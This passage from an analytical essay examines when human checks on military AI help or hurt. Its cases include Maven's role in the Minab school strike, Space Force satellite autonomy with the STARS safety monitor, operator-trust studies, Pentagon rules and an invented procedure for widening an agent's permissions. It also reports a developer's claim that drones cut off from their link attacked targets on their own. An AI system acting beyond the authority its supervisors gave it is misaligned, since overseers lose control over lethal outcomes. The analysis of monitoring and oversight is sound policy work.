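It is therefore unclear how much AI contributed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The false label was in the database before Maven processed it, and officers working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. AI may still have made people less likely to notice the error, by speeding up the work or by encouraging them to expect a warning. To separate these effects, investigators would need to know who looked at the Minab entry, how long they spent on it and what Maven showed them.

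The strongest evidence that a better human check would have helped concerns the staff who protected civilians. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, though the rules didn't require such a review. If ten minutes per target had been enough to spot a school, ten specialists could have checked the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day in about two working days, while one would have needed about a month.

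Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguishes such pre-planned targets from ones that appear during combat, when forces have no time to plan. The school had stood there for years, and the United States chose when to start the war. A few days' delay might have weakened the attack, for instance if Iran had moved its commanders or weapons, but it wouldn't have made the school harder to identify.

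The Pentagon disputes parts of this account or declines to discuss it. In May, Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, which is critical of the strike. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact. It also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way, while other officials described it as nearly complete, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

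Palantir has reportedly changed its software since the strike so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. This could catch another outdated entry if the software has access to the analysts' notes or recent images. But it would also give officers a better reason to trust a target that the software hasn't flagged, so they may be less likely to catch any error it misses.

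### When it helps to remove the human

Auto GCAS is the only one of the four systems with good evidence that acting without approval saved lives. The table compares the conditions in which each one worked.

| Case | Time to act | Ease of verification | Cost of a false action | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Under four minutes | Correct data on board, but easy to misread under stress | 290 civilians killed | Airline passengers if the crew fire, the ship's crew if they wrongly hold fire |
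| Patriot, Tornado incident | About a minute | Hard, with little information from other units | Two friendly aircrew killed | Friendly aircrew if the battery fires, its own crew and those it protects if it wrongly holds fire |
| Auto GCAS | A second or two | Easy for the computer, often impossible for the pilot | Usually a brief, unwanted climb | Mainly the pilot |
| Maven, Minab strike | Days or more for a pre-planned target | Recent satellite images could have shown a school | More than 150 people killed | Mainly civilians near the target |

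Auto GCAS works partly because it can identify a threat more reliably than a Patriot battery can. The ground doesn't move or disguise itself, and engineers can map it in advance. A Patriot battery has to infer what an object is from its speed, its path and signals that may be missing, for example because a transponder is broken. An enemy can also try to deceive it. A shortage of time doesn't explain the difference, because the Patriot crew also had very little time, and an automatic system would have made the same mistake of firing at the Tornado sooner than they did.

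The two mistakes Auto GCAS can make also differ in severity. If it acts unnecessarily, the pilot is annoyed but can resume his dive, whereas he dies if it fails to act when it should. A fair number of false alarms is therefore acceptable, and the main reason to limit them is that annoyed pilots switch the system off. With a weapon, acting wrongly can be irreversible, as when a missile hits an airliner. In the net-gain calculation, a human check on a weapon may therefore be worth keeping even if it catches only a small share of errors, provided that the delay doesn't cause more deaths than the check prevents.

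The pilot is also the person the machine protects. He knows it is there, benefits if it works, and has strong reason to report its faults. The children in Minab had no such relationship with the software or with the officers who approved the target. This difference affects how quickly anyone hears about a system's errors, though not how accurate the system is. A pilot can complain about a nuisance pull-up as soon as he lands. Nine months after the Minab strike, the people it affected were still waiting for an official explanation.

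In the other three cases, people approved the attacks on the airliner, the Tornado and the school, so the human check did not prevent them. Removing the check would have helped only if the machine would have held fire on its own, and there is no evidence that it would have. Patriot had already misclassified the Tornado, Maven had already put forward the school, and nobody knows what an automatic rule would have done with Flight 655. Better displays, training with false alarms and checking recent images address the failures more directly than removing the check would.

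The conditions can also change for a single weapon. If dozens of missiles are approaching a Patriot battery and every friendly aircraft is known to be on the ground, taking a minute to check could lead to many deaths, while a false alarm would waste only an interceptor. The battery's situation is then closer to the F-16's than to that of the battery that shot down the Tornado, even though the equipment and crew may be the same.

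## Applying the question to Space Force operations

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little outside information. Guardians can face the same problem when working with machines hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The Space Force tracks objects in orbit, flies military satellites, protects them from attack and warns of missile launches. Its leaders want software to take over parts of this work.

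The question matters to the Space Force mainly because of the number of satellites. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in '23; Now It's Looking to Automate Ops*, Seth Whitworth, a senior Space Force official for cyber and data, recalls that as a lieutenant he flew one satellite while his partner flew another. He expects a single operator with AI to control several. In Defense One's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*, he asks how much trust it would take for one Guardian to review 10, 20 or 1,000, and says he doesn't know the number. Suppose each satellite raises one alert in an eight-hour shift and each alert takes five minutes to check. Checking the alerts from 20 satellites would take 100 minutes. Checking those from 1,000 would take 83 hours, so the Guardian would have to cut each check to 29 seconds or leave most of them to software.

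Contact is also intermittent. A satellite in low orbit is in view of a given ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, and without other stations or a relay, operators must wait for a later pass. The review time *t* in the net-gain formula must include that wait. If a satellite needs approval just after losing contact, a ten-second check could be delayed by more than an hour. A Guardian on the loop can monitor the satellite and intervene only during contact.

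Guardians also have less information to check a recommendation against. Allie Anderson, an aerospace engineer at CU Boulder, points out that nobody is on site with a satellite to supply context, and that operators can't always get all the data in real time. Past wars provide little data because, as far as the public record shows, no country has destroyed another's satellite in one. Developers therefore have to rely on simulations and peacetime data, and an evaluator who needs 30 wartime cases to estimate an error rate may have none.

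The four tasks differ in how long a decision can take and in how directly it affects lives. The times below are rough.

| Task | Time to decide | Where a human could fit | Lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | Minutes to days | Sets priorities, then watches or approves the schedule | Mostly indirect, but direct for crewed spacecraft |
| Flying satellites | Often hours for a possible collision, seconds when close to another object | On the loop for routine control, in the loop for risky manoeuvres | Mostly indirect |
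| Protecting satellites from attack | Minutes to hours | In the loop for any hostile response | Indirect, through lost services and escalation |
| Missile warning and defence | Seconds to about half an hour | Depends on the response | Direct |

### Tracking objects

The Space Force has too few telescopes to watch every satellite and piece of debris at once, so it has to decide where to point each telescope. It has fielded a prototype called MACHINA to help. A Guardian enters an objective, such as keeping track of one satellite in a high orbit. The software breaks the objective into requests for particular telescopes and fits them into a worldwide schedule.

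Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, interviewed people from three groups: testers of MACHINA, operators who watch for threats to important satellites, and operators of a deep-space telescope network. The text mentions eight participants, but the table lists seven, with nine months to 40 years of experience. The hour-long interviews covered the hardest parts of the job, times when participants had to improvise, and what they wanted from an AI partner. The researchers identified 22 needs and published examples of them.

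Participants wanted to know why MACHINA had chosen a schedule and to see a simulation of it before it ran. One said that observations fail for reasons users can't see. Four operators sketched a display with a timeline of successful and missed observations, and alerts for the few misses that mattered. Participants would not let MACHINA decide which objects had priority, because a person may know about a political event or a change in the commander's intent that is missing from the software's data. One also wanted a human to approve every schedule before it ran.

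These last two wishes give the human different roles. A Guardian who sets priorities and leaves the scheduling to MACHINA is on the loop, while one who approves each schedule is in the loop. Setting priorities seems the better use of her time. The best schedule for a large network is so hard to compute that the software can only approximate it. A Guardian reviewing the result can't easily tell whether a better schedule exists, but she can tell whether this one includes the satellite her commander is worried about.

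The study can't show whether an operator would catch a bad schedule, because nobody in it accepted or rejected one. Three participants also tested MACHINA for its developers, which may have made them more favourable to it than other operators would be. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that no single measure captures how good a schedule is, so a break-even error rate would be hard to work out even with a larger study.

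A missed observation is routine and rarely hurts anyone. It directly endangers lives only when an untracked object is heading for a crewed station. Otherwise any harm comes later, for example if a collision destroys a satellite that soldiers use to communicate.

### Flying satellites

The Air Force Research Laboratory has gone further with satellite control than with scheduling. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year programme, STARS, on satellites that inspect or dock with others. A neural network steers the satellite while a human operator stays on the loop. Developers train the network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results.

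Nobody can test such a network in every situation, so STARS puts a safety monitor between the network and the thrusters. At each step the network requests an action, u_des, and the monitor passes on an action, u_act. In its main form, the monitor chooses u_act to

minimise ‖u_act − u_des‖², subject to every safety constraint.

If the requested action is safe, the monitor leaves it unchanged. If it isn't, the monitor makes the smallest change that keeps the satellite within its limits. These include slowing down near another satellite, keeping the battery charged and not pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun. The satellite must also stay on a path that wouldn't lead to a collision even if its thrusters failed, a limit particularly well suited to intermittent contact. For limits that don't fit this method, such as total fuel use, the monitor switches to a backup controller.

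The monitor resembles Auto GCAS, which also acts without approval and otherwise does not interfere. Joseph Lyons, who studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, helped write the STARS paper. Guardians advised on the design of an interface that lets an operator choose between networks trained for different priorities, such as saving fuel or time. The operator can also set, rank or switch off the safety limits, and override the network with scripted commands. A timeline would show the operator when the monitor intervened and why.

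In engineering tests, the networks and most versions of the monitor ran in under two milliseconds on processors suitable for spacecraft, and the system coped with disturbances when drones stood in for satellites in a laboratory. But Hobbs and colleagues left the study of operators to future work, so the programme has no findings on whether Guardians direct the system well or trust it when they should. It is also not yet known where the system would rank on the scale proposed in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022).

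A network trained with the monitor running, and without a penalty for triggering it, came to depend on the monitor in risky situations instead of learning to act safely. This matters when deciding how much control to give operators, because an operator who switches off a limit might remove a safeguard the network relies on. A study of the interface should test whether operators understand this risk.

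The monitor can also check people. In a Georgia Tech experiment, a human steered a satellite mock-up with a joystick while the monitor kept the mock-up's sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. This suggests that the machine could enforce limits on both humans and software when engineers can write those limits as equations, such as limits on distance and speed. A human would still have to judge whether the mission is wise and whether another country will see an approach as a threat, because those judgments can't be reduced to equations.

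### Testing before anyone trusts the system

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" in space systems, where operators won't trust a system without extensive tests, but nobody will test it extensively in orbit until they trust it. Mistakes in orbit are expensive. In 2005, a NASA spacecraft called DART was supposed to meet another satellite without human help, but collided with it after a series of faults.

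The proposed tests become steadily more realistic. Developers start with simple simulations, move to detailed ones, and then run the software on a flight processor and connect it to real sensors and actuators. Next, they use robots or drones that imitate a satellite's motion. At every stage, the software's decisions must affect what happens next. Engineers traditionally test spacecraft software on recorded data, which shows that the program runs but not what would result from its decisions. Once the satellite is in orbit, a separate program checks the network for signs of trouble while the safety monitor enforces the limits.

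In their case study, a controller that grew out of STARS went from simulation to a test in orbit. It controlled only which way the satellite pointed, which is safer than controlling where it goes. Pointing the wrong way can cut off power or communication, but operators can usually manage those risks.

*Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) recommends involving operators early by running the software on old data from a similar satellite and letting them judge its responses. This takes few resources, and a Guardian may recognise a fault she once handled. But the old data can't show what would have happened if the software had acted differently, so the test has the weakness that Hobbs and Bissonnette's team want to avoid. The paper also describes DORRE, a planned mission in which student teams and autonomous software would respond to the same events. That would compare humans with machines, but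 measuring the value of a check would require a third group of humans reviewing the software. DORRE had not flown when the paper appeared.

The Space Force is more cautious about automating some decisions than others. Shannon Pallone, who buys command-and-control systems for the service, said at a conference covered in the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026) that automating checks on a satellite's health was much easier than letting the satellite decide for itself to dodge another object. She said the service isn't comfortable with letting satellites make that decision yet, because it can't retrieve a satellite and a crash may leave debris in orbit for a very long time.

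Most collision warnings leave enough time for a human check. If the warning comes a day ahead, a ten-minute review is harmless as long as the satellite can still receive its orders. The check is useful if the Guardian has information the software lacks, such as another operator's plan to move a satellite. It becomes harder to justify if one person has hundreds of warnings to review, or if two satellites are so close that they could collide before the Guardian can respond.

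### Protecting satellites from attack

When a satellite stops working, its operators first have to find out whether it broke or was attacked. Engineers work this out from incomplete data and old documents, and their experience leaves with them when they change posts. *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central* (Leonard, 2026) describes a tool that First Lieutenant Kealy Murphy of the Space Force is building, which uses a language model to search engineering records for information about a fault. Murphy expects it to reduce operators' workload, but it was still in development in spring 2026.

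Faults are far more common than attacks, so even accurate software would raise many false alarms, as with Patriot. Suppose satellites suffer 1,000 faults and two attacks, and software labels 99% of each correctly. It will probably recognise both attacks, but it will also mislabel ten faults as attacks, so five in six of its attack warnings will be false. A commander who responded to every warning could provoke a conflict.

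Gaps in tracking add to the danger. An operator whom Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed said the current system would misidentify two objects if they swapped places while no telescope was tracking them. Software could then attribute a harmless satellite's movements to a hostile one. A human looking at the same records would make the same mistake, so another observation would help more than a second opinion.

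A human reviewer is most useful for knowing things the records don't contain, such as news of a crisis or an announcement that a neighbouring satellite is about to move. In MASH, Guardians tried tools that recommend actions, but Henley gives no figures on how well they reviewed the recommendations. Lives are usually at stake only indirectly. People might die because a jammed satellite cuts off navigation or communication, or in retaliation for an attack that never happened.

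### Missile warning and defence

Guardians' decisions affect lives most directly in missile warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch. An intercontinental missile then takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a short-range one may take only a few minutes. How much checking makes sense depends on what actions the warning triggers.

**Alerting people to take cover.** In January 2020 American satellites detected Iranian missiles heading for Al Asad air base in Iraq. Nobody there died, though more than 100 people suffered brain injuries. The satellite warning wasn't the only reason nobody died, since intelligence had already suggested that an attack was coming. The case still shows why an alert of this kind needs little review, because people can die if it comes late, and a false alarm only sends them to a bunker unnecessarily.

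The harm from delaying an alert here rises sharply once troops no longer have time to reach shelter, rather than growing at a steady rate as the simple formula assumes. If troops have five minutes between detection and impact and need four to reach shelter, a 30-second check does no harm, but a 90-second check leaves some of them in the open. The best arrangement may be to send the alert automatically and let a Guardian cancel it, although troops could learn to ignore alerts if false alarms are frequent.

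**Shooting the missile down.** In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield, now called Golden Dome. The plans include interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines are still burning, about three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, detecting and tracking the missile takes 40, and an interceptor needs 120 to reach it. That would leave 20 seconds for all decisions. A human could hardly verify anything in that time, so she would mainly be deciding beforehand whether to put the system in automatic mode, as with Patriot. A false alarm could kill the crew of a peaceful launch, not just waste an interceptor.

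Retaliating after a false warning of a nuclear missile attack could kill millions of people, and every warning of such an attack so far has been false. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

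This is the best-known case of a human check that worked, but it supports requiring independent evidence at least as strongly as it supports relying on human judgement. A rule requiring radar to confirm the launch would have given the same answer, and a different officer might have believed the satellites.

Current plans could make such independence harder to keep. US Space Command, which directs military operations in space, signed its first AI strategy in March 2025, with missile defence among its priorities. Albon (2025), in *Space Command using experimentation to field high-need capabilities*, reports that the command has put Maven into its operations centre and tested software that combines missile-warning and missile-defence data into a single picture. This should save decision time, though General Stephen Whiting, who leads the command, didn't say how much. But if the same software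 processes both the first report and the data that should confirm it, one fault could corrupt both, and the operator would see two sources agreeing.

### How trust changes during a task

A Guardian watching many satellites might start a shift sceptical of an AI's recommendations and end it accepting all of them, and a questionnaire at the end would miss the change. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave a team led by the University of California, Davis, $900,000 over three years to predict such changes as they happen, partly from sensors the operator wears. More than half of the money went to CU Boulder. Torin Clark, who works on the project there, hopes that systems will eventually adapt to how much their operators trust them. He also co-wrote two studies that follow this approach.

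In the first study, *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to supervise software that looked for troops in satellite data. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds, and participants could let them stand or open the images and disagree. They also chose areas for the satellites to photograph. On four separate days they worked with four versions of the software, two that were right 84% of the time and two that were right 67% of the time. At each accuracy level, one version gave explanations in natural language and the other was terse. Nobody told participants how reliable the versions were.

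The task paused every 45 seconds for participants to rate their trust on a sliding scale, which produced 2,304 ratings. The researchers also recorded brain activity, heart rate, breathing, sweating, eye movements and clicks. Their model's predictions accounted for about 64% of the variation in trust ratings in trials it wasn't trained on. Half of its predictions were within about 0.08 of the participant's rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

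These trials came from the same 12 people whose other trials had trained the model, so the result doesn't show that the model would work for a new operator. The version fitted to all the data also kept 14 items from participants' background questionnaires. With so few people, those items could identify each participant and reveal how high that person's ratings usually were. Another measure available to the model was a rating that participants gave after each trial, which a live system wouldn't have in time.

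The second study, *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of task with ten people and inferred trust from their brain activity alone. Participants rated their trust every 30 seconds, and their pay depended partly on how accurately they corrected the software. In the examples the researchers chose, one person's ratings swung across 0.76 of the scale in a single trial, another's drifted gradually across 0.32, and a third's stayed within 0.15. A single rating afterwards could have been the same for all three. The paper doesn't report how many people followed each pattern.

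A model that allowed for change over time and for complicated links between brain activity and trust matched the ratings better than a model that treated each moment separately. Its predictions also rose and fell more closely with the ratings than those of a simpler model that allowed for change over time, but its errors weren't significantly smaller than the simpler model's.

Neither model measures whether the operator's trust is justified. A sensor estimate of 0.8 may be about right for the software that is correct 84% of the time but too high for the less accurate software. A calibrated display would have to account for which software she was using. In orbital operations, where feedback is slow and examples are few, perhaps nobody would know. Using the estimate simply to reassure an operator whose trust had fallen would be risky, because she might have noticed a real fault.

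### From a pause to automated control

The Space Force has publicly moved from caution about chatbots to experiments with satellite control. In September 2023 the service told Guardians to stop using generative AI tools such as ChatGPT while it studied the risks. Whitworth said leaders feared data leaks. By June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory had released a chatbot for airmen and Guardians, who used it mainly for office work such as performance reviews. Success with such work is weak evidence for trusting AI with a satellite. The 2023 pause wasn't a judgement on satellite control either, because it covered a different kind of software.

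In December 2024, officials said the Space Rapid Capabilities Office was buying software for automated satellite operations and experimenting with it on test satellites in orbit. Two months later, Whitworth said the Space Force had to work out where it could "pull guardians out." He also said the service was still discussing which operations to automate and how far to trust the technology.

In March 2025 the Space Force published a data and AI action plan for that fiscal year. It covered governance, AI skills, faster adoption and partnerships, so it was mainly a plan for preparing the service to use AI rather than a list of decisions that a human must approve.

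Pallone said her team removed the automation from a command-and-control system because battle managers couldn't explain its answers to their bosses. Once people had practised with the system and understood how it reached a decision, the team could add the automation back. This kept operators from approving recommendations they didn't understand. But operators who can explain an answer may still not know whether it is right, and Pallone gave no figures for errors before or after the change.

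Autonomy Global's *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens* describes a Space Force laboratory for human-machine teaming and compares building trust in AI models with sending Guardians to basic training. The comparison fails when many satellites run the same software, because every copy may make the same mistake on the same day, unlike trained Guardians, whose mistakes will differ. Dolan describes the pull-down effect as a risk because one unreliable machine can damage trust in good ones, but losing trust in all the machines may be correct when they run identical software.

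### Too slow, or too important to automate

Patrick Biltgen, who works on AI at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, told Defense One that human supervision could come to reduce safety as automated systems become more capable and better connected, because a distracted supervisor could do more harm than good. His worst case is a tired junior operator, alone on Christmas Eve, with too much data to understand and full authority to shut everything down.

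Dave Prakash, who directs AI governance at the same firm, also said that Guardians save no time if they have to use the AI and then repeat the work by hand to check it. Booz Allen, which employs both men, sells AI services and would gain from wider automation, but the ratio of 1,000 satellites per Guardian supports their argument. Someone with 29 seconds per alert will mostly accept the AI's recommendation.

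Pallone, by contrast, said that blind trust in the machine would never be right for the Space Force's work, because mistakes in orbit can be permanent and the service has little experience with the technology. Attacks add the risk of escalation, so a wrong response to one ambiguous event could do far more harm than the routine errors that software avoids. If a reviewer has a real chance of catching an error that could start a war, preventing one such error would justify many reviews that achieve nothing.

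The two sides mostly disagree about that condition. Biltgen imagines an operator who has too much data and nobody to help her, while the people who want a human check imagine one with time and independent information. Both operators could exist in the same service, the first watching a missile climb and the second reviewing a collision warning a day ahead. When the data are poor, the case for supervision is also weaker than it seems, because missing data handicap the human too. Missing data are a reason to wait for better evidence if there is time, and to limit what the system may do if there isn't.

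None of these studies compares lives saved with and without a human check. Fitzgerald and colleagues collected opinions, STARS tested software, and the university team predicted trust ratings. The armed forces may have run such comparisons in classified exercises, but outsiders can't use them.

A simulator would be a reasonable way to start studying missile warning. Crews would see recorded and invented launches, along with a few false alarms, and researchers would compare the alerts crews approved with those the software would have sent on its own. They could count the false alerts crews stopped and the seconds of warning troops would have lost while crews checked, then estimate casualties from how long people need to reach shelter. Estimating deaths from a damaged communications satellite would be much harder, because the number would depend on who needed the satellite that day and whether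 they had another way to call for help.

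## Deciding whether to keep, loosen or remove the check

Commanders have to decide how much software may do without a human check long before anyone can count the deaths the check prevents or causes. The rules they follow mostly leave that decision to them.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first signed in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that this doesn't require a human in the loop for every use of force, or specify where the judgement should happen. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study of West Point cadets, directed a Pentagon policy office when the revision came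 out. He told reporters that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive applies only to weapon systems and excludes cyber tools, so it doesn't cover a medic's triage list or a supply planner's route. For decision support, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Pentagon strategy leaves responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel, but this doesn't settle how carefully they must check those decisions. Whether targeting software counts as a weapon system is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system itself if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a wider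 lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon can write a more exact rule than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its instruction on AI-generated code specifies which decisions need a check, what the check involves and who is responsible for it. Since 8 September 2026, a human has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that affect security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction treats all AI-generated code as unverified and lists what reviewers must look for, including subtle bugs.

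Several changes in 2026 favoured speed. The Pentagon's January AI strategy called for an "AI first" force and for models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military use. In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the doctrine foresees a move from humans in the loop, who start actions, to humans on the loop, who monitor actions that AI starts. The doctrine also says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so both statements could be true.

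On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The directive's 2023 wording may therefore no longer be in force. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, so that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Having a human on the loop could satisfy this requirement.

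Congress has considered firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Kelly also introduced two separate bills, but neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

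British rules are broader, because the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout defence, including triage aids as well as missiles. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for using AI ethically. For weapons that select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase.

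The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed, also covers decision support. Under it, states should give systems well-defined uses, test them throughout their lives, train people in ways that reduce automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't require a human to approve each action. In UN talks in 2026, the United States and Russia got a requirement for humans to verify AI-selected targets removed from a draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report.

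### How Army Cyber Command decides

US Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, has one of the few working procedures that officials have publicly described. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for a few jobs such as data engineering. It has since begun planning a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described the procedure at an Army conference in October, and MeriTalk and Ceder, of Military Times, reported his remarks.

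The command gives each agent the same work role as a human and trains it as it would train a person. Staff watch the agents do routine tasks, and every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. If the humans find a problem, they retrain the agent. A governance board then decides whether the agent may do a given task unsupervised or a human should keep checking it. Eubank said this happens daily and weekly, and that for now all the work has a human in the loop.

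That last claim depends on when the check happens. If an analyst reviews the agent's work only at the end of the day, a bad decision may already have caused harm. The two accounts don't specify when each task is checked.

Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, two days of the agent's output would take 13 days to check. Keeping up with one agent would therefore require six to seven full-time reviewers. Whatever the evidence shows, the command will be under pressure to check less, so the board's standards are important.

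To judge a task, the board would need to know how often the agent makes errors when it works alone, how much harm a typical error and a rare serious one would do, how many errors reviewers catch, how many correct decisions they wrongly change, and how long they take. It would need these figures for each task because an agent that passes a course may fail on a case slightly unlike the ones it trained on, while a human analyst who passes the same course can usually handle it.

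Neither account includes a pass mark, a number of trials or the signs that would lead the board to withdraw permission. The command has a good reason to keep some of this secret, since an attacker who knew which alerts no human sees could tailor an attack to them. The command could still publish its method without the thresholds.

The question of whether to keep, loosen or remove the check will soon be more pressing. Under Project Griffin, the Army planned to give contracts to two of more than 100 applicants for software that responds to intrusions by itself, within limits that a human operator sets. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover such tools, so the board's own standards matter more for them than they would for a missile.

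### Widening permission step by step

An invented example shows how a board could set such standards. An agent watches an army network for malware and can disconnect any computer it judges to be infected. Quickly disconnecting an infected computer stops the malware from spreading, but disconnecting a healthy one may cut off someone who needs it.

The board starts by defining the task and its limits. The agent may disconnect office laptops and ordinary servers, but never a computer that runs air defences or a field hospital, and never more than 20 computers an hour. The board must also decide in advance whether the agent stops or carries on if it loses contact with its supervisors. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian developer's claim that ten drones, cut off from their communications link, went on to find and attack targets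 by themselves.

Next, the agent runs alongside people for a few weeks, recording what it would do but disconnecting nothing. One group of analysts decides each case without seeing the agent's answer, and another group sees the answer and accepts or rejects it. Graders who don't know where each decision came from then judge whether it was right. The first group's results show how well people do alone, and comparing the second group's results with the agent's own shows what the human check adds. The trial can't show how an attacker would react to the agent's decisions, because none of them take effect.

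Then the board counts errors and overrides (rejected recommendations). Suppose 1,000 cases give these results:

| Computers | Cases | Agent's errors | Errors reviewers corrected | Right decisions reviewers spoiled | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptops | 600 | 5 | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Servers | 400 | 30 | 23 | 6 | +17 |
| All | 1,000 | 35 | 25 | 15 | +10 |

Selective review, in this case checking only the servers, would work better than keeping the check on everything. A board that looked only at the bottom row would miss this, because review improves the total by ten decisions. The board would also learn little from the number of overrides alone. If overrides fell from 40 to 10 over the following months, the agent might have improved or the reviewers might have stopped looking. The board would need planted errors or a fresh grading of the cases to find out which.

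The reviewers overrode only 11 laptop decisions, and the board picked out laptops after seeing the results, so it should confirm the finding on new cases before it widens permission. It should also count serious failures separately. Here, a serious failure means disconnecting a laptop that troops need during an operation. Suppose the agent gets through 300 new laptop cases without one. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

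(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the board can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent handles 200 laptops a day, a 1% rate would mean about two serious failures daily. The board may accept that for laptops, but it would be unacceptable for air defences.

The calculation is easy to misuse in three ways:

- **The trials may not be independent.** If the 300 cases come from 30 attacks that each produced ten nearly identical alerts, the board really has about 30 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.
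- **The board may ignore a failure.** One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. If the board instead discards that run and starts again until it gets a clean one, an unsafe agent will eventually pass.
- **The agent may change.** Trials of last month's version don't show how this month's will behave. Army Cyber Command retrains its agents whenever reviewers find a problem, so an agent there might never complete 300 trials in one version unless the board freezes it for the length of the test.

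If the laptop results hold up, the board lets the agent disconnect laptops by itself and keeps the check on servers. It then has to watch for drift, a change in how well the agent performs. Drift can happen even if the software stays the same, because users install new programs and attackers change their methods. Homeland Security News Wire adds that a system which keeps learning after deployment can move away from the behaviour testers certified, and that an enemy can distort the data it learns from.

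The board can detect drift by having analysts review a random 5% of the laptop cases, or 70 a week if there are 200 cases a day. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the analysts should find an error in most fortnights. The board might decide beforehand to withdraw permission if the analysts find three errors in one week. With a 1% error rate, this rule would cause a false alarm about one week in 30. If the error rate rose to 5%, the board would detect the rise within a week about two times in three.

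Other events could end permission immediately, such as one serious failure, a software update, or a kind of attack that wasn't in the trials. Writing them down in advance matters because people who depend on an agent will find reasons to keep it running. Withdrawing permission also requires people who can still do the work. One of Kelly's bills is meant to protect human skills as AI enters military use. Even with skilled staff, a command whose agents do months of work in days couldn't hand it all back to people, so it needs to plan which tasks it would drop.

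Permission does not have to keep growing in this sequence. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, of the counter-drone weapons maker Epirus, describes a path on which humans start in the loop and end up outside it. That path may suit weapons that have seconds to stop a mass of drones. For the servers in the example, the evidence supports keeping the check, and could continue to for years.

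### Who would do this work

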